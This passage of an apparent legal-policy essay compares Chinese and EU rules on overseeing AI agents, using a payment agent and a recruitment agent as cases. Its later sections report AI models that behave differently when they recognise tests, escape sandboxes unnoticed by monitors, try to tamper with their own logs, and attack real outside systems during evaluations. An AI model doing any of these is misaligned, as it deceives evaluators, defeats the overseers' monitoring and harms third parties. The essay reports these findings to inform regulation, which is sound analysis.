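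In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people usually cannot perform the oversight such policies expect, and that requiring it makes it easier for governments to justify flawed systems. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight works before they use an algorithm.

The Act partly addresses this. Article 26 requires human overseers to have authority and support as well as competence, so a recruiter who can flag a problem but cannot act on it does not meet this requirement. The fines fall on providers, deployers and other operators, not on the employee who missed the error. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. A software company therefore cannot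 reduce what it owes an injured patient by blaming an inattentive nurse, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

The Act is weaker on what happens inside the deployer. It does not protect an overseer from dismissal for using the stop button too often, or from discipline for failing to use it. It also does not require the deployer to show that anyone could catch the system's errors in the time available, the same problem as expecting a driver to take over a car within seconds. An authority checking compliance with Article 26 could ask how long overseers spend on each case, how often they disagree with the system and what happened the last time one of them stopped it, but the Act does not expressly require the deployer to record this.

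## Two agent failures examined under Chinese and EU law

In the first case, a man lets his phone's built-in agent pay for purchases, then tells it to sort out the family's summer holiday. It buys a non-refundable package tour for 20,000 yuan (about US$2,900) without showing him a confirmation screen. In the second, a manufacturer builds a recruitment agent on an open-source model and runs it on its own servers. The agent reads CVs, ranks applicants and emails the rejections itself. For a month it misreads dates on two-column CVs and rejects 200 applicants who have the required experience.

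The table shows the answers to the four questions for each failure, both if it happened in China and if it happened in the EU. It shows the EU's high-risk duties as they will apply from December 2027.

| Question | Phone agent, China | Phone agent, EU | Recruitment agent, China | Recruitment agent, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act before release? | Phone maker, agent provider and payment company | Mainly the payment company | Employer, through a privacy impact assessment | Employer, as provider, with the full high-risk duties |
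| Who can intervene during use? | User; payment company, through its limits | User, when the payment company asks him to authenticate | Staff, if the employer assigns any; an applicant who refuses an automated decision | An overseer the employer must assign; an applicant who demands human review |
| What record exists? | Payment records for three years; network logs for six months | Payment company's proof of authentication | Impact assessment for three years; network logs for six months | Logs of the agent's operation for at least six months; technical documents for ten years |
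| Who pays? | Payment company if the payment was unauthorised and it cannot prove the user's fault; otherwise perhaps the agent provider | Payment company if the payment was unauthorised; otherwise perhaps the agent provider | Employer, if the applicant proves a loss | Employer, if the applicant proves damage |

China requires more companies to act before the phone agent goes on sale than the EU does, but the EU requires far more before the recruitment agent is used, so neither system does better in both cases.

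### The holiday nobody confirmed

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, probably does not apply to the phone agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones, and most of the Act's duties cover only high-risk systems. Shopping is not one of the eight high-risk areas in Annex III. An AI system can also be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, and *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026) notes that these products include radio equipment. A phone is radio equipment, but software that buys holidays is not a safety component of it.

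*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine categories by what they do. A finance agent that pays invoices becomes high-risk if it assesses someone's creditworthiness, and a customer service agent that issues refunds becomes high-risk if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. An agent that spends its owner's money does neither, so it isn't high-risk on those grounds. The AI Act still requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, and it has separate rules for the developer of the underlying model, but none of these rules requires the agent to show the man a confirmation screen.

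His protection in the EU therefore comes from payment law. The Payment Services Directive requires strong authentication, such as a fingerprint on a registered phone, for most electronic payments. If he did not authorise the payment, the payment company must normally refund him by the end of the next working day, and it must prove that the payment was authenticated.

Chinese rules apply to more of the companies because the agent is a public service on a phone sold to the public. The phone maker needs a risk assessment for network access, and the agent provider probably needs a generative AI filing. On 24 August 2026, the Payment & Clearing Association of China, an industry body, issued a convention on agent payments, which binds only its members and is not law. An association official, quoted in 第一财经's *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (2026), said that whoever provides the payment service bears primary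 responsibility for the safety of the user's account and money. Members must define what the agent may do and set transaction limits. Before they let agents start payments for the public on their own, they should report to the association, test the service, and arrange human support and a fallback if it fails.

In August, Lu Lei, a deputy governor of China's central bank, said that existing industry rules and dispute procedures assume that a person makes the final decision on a transaction, according to Xinhua's *当AI帮人决策“买单”，如何筑牢支付安全底线* (2026). That assumption still holds for most agent payments, but Jia Tianrong's *AI开始“摸钱包”了* (2026) reports that JD Technology's ClawTip already lets an agent compare offers, decide and pay within a preset limit.

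In both systems, the man's refund depends on what he authorised when he turned on the payment function. If he set a limit of 5,000 yuan, the payment was clearly unauthorised and the payment company should have blocked it. If he agreed to any travel purchase up to 30,000 yuan, he probably has to claim against the agent provider for doing the job badly. Jia reports that the user agreements of Alipay and other platforms treat AI-assisted operations as the user's own, at the user's risk. A Chinese court does not have to accept that, because the Civil Code invalidates standard terms that unreasonably exempt the company that wrote them from liability. The man would find it harder to challenge a setting he chose himself.

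If the agent had ordered a television, he could usually have returned it unopened within seven days in China or 14 in the EU. That right would have helped him more than any of the AI rules, but it does not apply to a package tour. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not help him either, because his loss is purely financial.

### The rejected applicants

The recruitment agent harms more people, but China's AI-specific rules barely apply to it. The manufacturer does not offer the agent to the public, so the agent needs no filing. However, a recruitment website that offered the same software to every job seeker in China would fall under the generative AI measures. Ethics review is unlikely to reach the expert stage, because wrongly rejecting an applicant does not endanger anyone's safety or health.

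That leaves the Personal Information Protection Law, which lets an applicant refuse a decision made by software alone. But the applicant might not learn from the rejection email that software made the decision.

In the EU, the same manufacturer is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes building it for one's own use. It must test and document the agent, design the oversight, and assign a competent person to carry it out. Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents as high-risk without qualification and add that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies.

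An agent with a memory might also store notes on which candidates managers liked and, after six months, rank people differently although nobody has changed its code. The manufacturer would then have to decide whether this was an adaptation it had planned for or a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. It cannot decide this without being able to trace the change. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift of this kind cannot currently satisfy the Act.

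Compensation is weak under both Chinese and EU law. Discrimination law covers rejection on grounds such as sex or ethnicity, but not rejection over a two-column CV. An applicant could rely on data protection law instead, but she has lost only a chance at the job. A court may find that chance hard to value if, for example, ten people would have reached the final interview.

### The arithmetic of approval

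Human approval of every action would seem to prevent both failures, but it would require many reviewers. If the manufacturer also used agents in purchasing and customer service, and together they took 10,000 actions a day, checking each action for 30 seconds would take about 83 hours a day. That would occupy more than ten people working eight hours without a break. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a company reviewing everything this way would comply with Article 14 on paper but miss its purpose.

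The usual alternative is to use software to select which actions people review. If a filter flags 1% of the actions, one person can review them in 50 minutes. But if 20 of the day's actions are harmful and the filter catches 90% of those, 18 reach the reviewer and two get through, which adds up to about 730 a year.

| Arrangement | Actions reviewed a day | Time | Harmful actions that get through |
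|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything and miss nothing | 10,000 | 83 hours | 0 |
| Filter catches 90%; reviewer misses nothing | 100 | 50 minutes | 2 |
| Filter catches 90%; reviewer misses one in five | 100 | 50 minutes | About 6 |
| Filter catches 55%; reviewer misses nothing | 100 | 50 minutes | 9 |

The third row is more realistic than the second, given how often people in the experiments on oversight accepted bad advice. The reviewer's job also becomes harder as the agent improves. With 20 harmful actions a day, 18 of the reviewer's 100 alarms are real. With two a day, only about two are, and a reviewer who has dismissed forty alarms in a row may dismiss the next one as well.

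Thirty seconds is also too short for some decisions. It may be enough to check a price, but a recruiter would need perhaps three minutes to read a CV, so reviewing 300 rejections a day would take 15 hours.

For these two failures, sorting actions by their consequences would work better than sorting them by how suspicious they look. A rule that held every payment above 1,000 yuan for approval would have stopped the holiday purchase, which probably looked normal. The agent could still spend the same sum in 20 smaller payments, so the rule also needs to cover the daily total. The manufacturer could hold rejection emails for 48 hours while a recruiter reads a sample, and cancel the batch if the sample shows a pattern.

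### When a model recognises the test

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. Greater autonomy makes all three more important because people see less of the system's work, but it can also make them less reliable.

Audits depend on a system behaving in the test as it will in use. On 2 December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, its findings from pre-release testing of the most advanced models. Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude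 in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so the 96% does not measure how misleading the test was. Anthropic's own audits come closer, using tools that read a model's internal states. They linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in those choices. A regulator would need that estimate to know how far to discount a good result.

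The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the evaluation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as evidence even when the model appears to think the setting is artificial.

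Both legal systems rely on staged tests. The CAC tests a chatbot through accounts that the company supplies, and most EU providers of high-risk systems will test their own products. An AI system can easily recognise a question bank full of forbidden subjects as a test, and probably also a phone agent's trial in a made-up shop. Even if a system doesn't recognise the test, success in one setting may not carry over to another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which an agent ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Regulators could rely less on staged tests by also asking for results from ordinary use, such as the share of an agent's purchases that users reversed in the first month.

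### Stopping an agent that has already acted

If the manufacturer's agents take their 10,000 actions over an eight-hour day, they act about once every three seconds. An employee who needs 30 seconds to understand an alarm and press stop will be too late to prevent about ten more actions. That may not matter if the agents are sorting files. But the phone agent can spend 20,000 yuan in a single action, and the man's stop button is useless by the time his bank notifies him.

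Neither Article 14 nor the Chinese opinions on agents define a safe state for an agent that someone stops halfway through a task. If a recruiter stops the recruitment agent after it has sent 60 of 100 rejections, those 60 people may already have accepted other jobs or stopped looking. Actions like these have to be controlled before the agent takes them, through a delay or a limit.

A stop control also depends on detecting that something is wrong. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitors can trigger automated safeguards or human review, but the limits of many techniques are poorly understood. In one of the December experiments, the researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried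 out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

That figure describes only a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Across all runs, including refusals, the model escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

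Models can also do more work without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor or a later investigator to read. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes.

Records may be vulnerable as well. Ifeng reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with their own logs, though their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. Chinese and EU law set minimum periods for keeping logs, but these are of little use if the agent can edit the logs, so the provider needs to store them where the agent has no write access. Nannini and colleagues similarly say that developers should enforce permissions outside the generative model. For example, an agent may ignore a payment limit written into its instructions, but a limit enforced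 on the payment company's server works whatever the agent does.

### Harm larger than the firm

Liability deters carelessness only up to what a company can lose. Suppose the phone agent comes from a start-up with assets of 5 million yuan, and the same fault makes 1,000 users' agents each buy a holiday in one afternoon, for a total loss of 20 million yuan. If the start-up is liable for all of it and has no insurance, each user gets back at most 5,000 yuan.

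The shortfall also affects decisions before release. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this fault, and a test costing 300,000 yuan would remove it. The expected loss to users is 1 million yuan, so the test is well worth its cost. But the start-up can lose only its 5 million yuan, so its own expected loss is 250,000 yuan. That is less than the price of the test, so a company that looked only at its own money would skip it.

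Autonomy makes such cases more likely because one fault can repeat across many users before anyone notices. Stricter liability would not solve the problem, because a company with 5 million yuan cannot pay 20 million under any rule. Car owners must carry insurance for this reason, but neither the AI Act nor China's AI rules require providers of shopping or recruitment agents to do the same.

China's payment rules offer a partial answer. They make a licensed payment company bear the loss from unauthorised payments, and such a company usually has more money than a start-up and can cap transactions. EU payment law works in much the same way. The rejected applicants have no such intermediary, so they depend on the employer being able to pay. If an agent damaged a power grid, even a large company's assets might not cover the loss, so regulators would have to rely on preventing the harm.

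### Systems that stay inside the developer

A laboratory may use a model for months before any customer does. During that period, the ethics measures are likely to be the only Chinese AI rules that apply, and they rely largely on the laboratory's own committee. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system is released or put into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It does cover a company's own use of a high-risk system, including the manufacturer's recruitment agent. The high-risk list does not include writing code or running experiments for a developer, so Article 14 would not apply to an agent used for those tasks.

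AI systems can still harm outsiders during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The affected organisations were not customers using a public service, so a rule that takes effect at public release would have applied too late to protect them.

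Anthropic could investigate because it had kept the transcripts, but finding the incidents was difficult. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million. The first stage of this scan flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, for Claude to review. Human reviewers would have needed about 77,000 hours to check them at 30 seconds each. The wider search found no other case as serious, though that result depends on one Claude model recognising another's misconduct.

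The UK has so far relied on persuasion at the development stage. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development, but says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

### What scholars make of the two approaches

Those who favour the Chinese approach value its speed and its fit to particular uses. Zhi Zhenfeng, for example, argues for narrow rules because AI's applications are so varied. *EADC* (2026), a paper on testing language models against both sets of rules, describes the Chinese system as more flexible and specific to each setting, though it does not rank the two. The phone agent case supports this view, since the payment association and the industry ministry each issued rules that bear directly on it within three months in 2026. The EU took about eight months to amend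 the AI Act, and the result for high-risk systems was mainly a delay.

The case for the EU's approach is that it regulates a system according to its use, whoever runs it. Nannini and colleagues defend leaving "agent" undefined in the Act, because a technology-neutral definition does not need rewriting whenever designs change. They think the existing framework addresses the risks of agents in principle. Prabhakar and colleagues, who compare the written policies of eight jurisdictions, find that the EU model gives rights and risk controls a clear legal basis but depends on institutional capacity and unfinished standards. The recruitment agent illustrates this finding, because EU law gives the applicants protections that China's public-service rules do not, but the main protections do not yet apply.

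*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) proposes combining the EU's protection of rights with China's strategic planning, American support for innovation and the technical standards of the engineering body IEEE. The dissertation rests largely on coding and counting themes in policy documents published between 2017 and 2024. This method can show what governments emphasise but not which rules prevent harm, and documents from that period contain little about agents.

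Other scholars doubt that either approach is enough. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that existing policies often do not directly address an agent's authority, monitoring and intervention. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) goes further and quotes a concern that human oversight "may be fundamentally incompatible" with systems designed to act independently. That is true of approving every action, as the 83 hours show, but less true of spending limits, delays and sampling, which leave the agent free to act within boundaries people set.

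Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the AI Act, but much of their criticism also applies to China. They argue that the Act treats an AI system as a bounded product with fairly stable risks and clearly separated roles, whereas an agent adapts and works through many companies' tools. China's filing system also examines a product at a single point in time. China's principle of primary responsibility simplifies the question of roles, since the regulator can start with one provider, but the phone agent still involves at least three companies.

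They also argue that intermittent checks do not equip regulators to oversee agents effectively or intervene in their actions. In both failures, the first to notice would probably be a victim: the man reading his bank statement, or an applicant who knows she met the requirements and complains.
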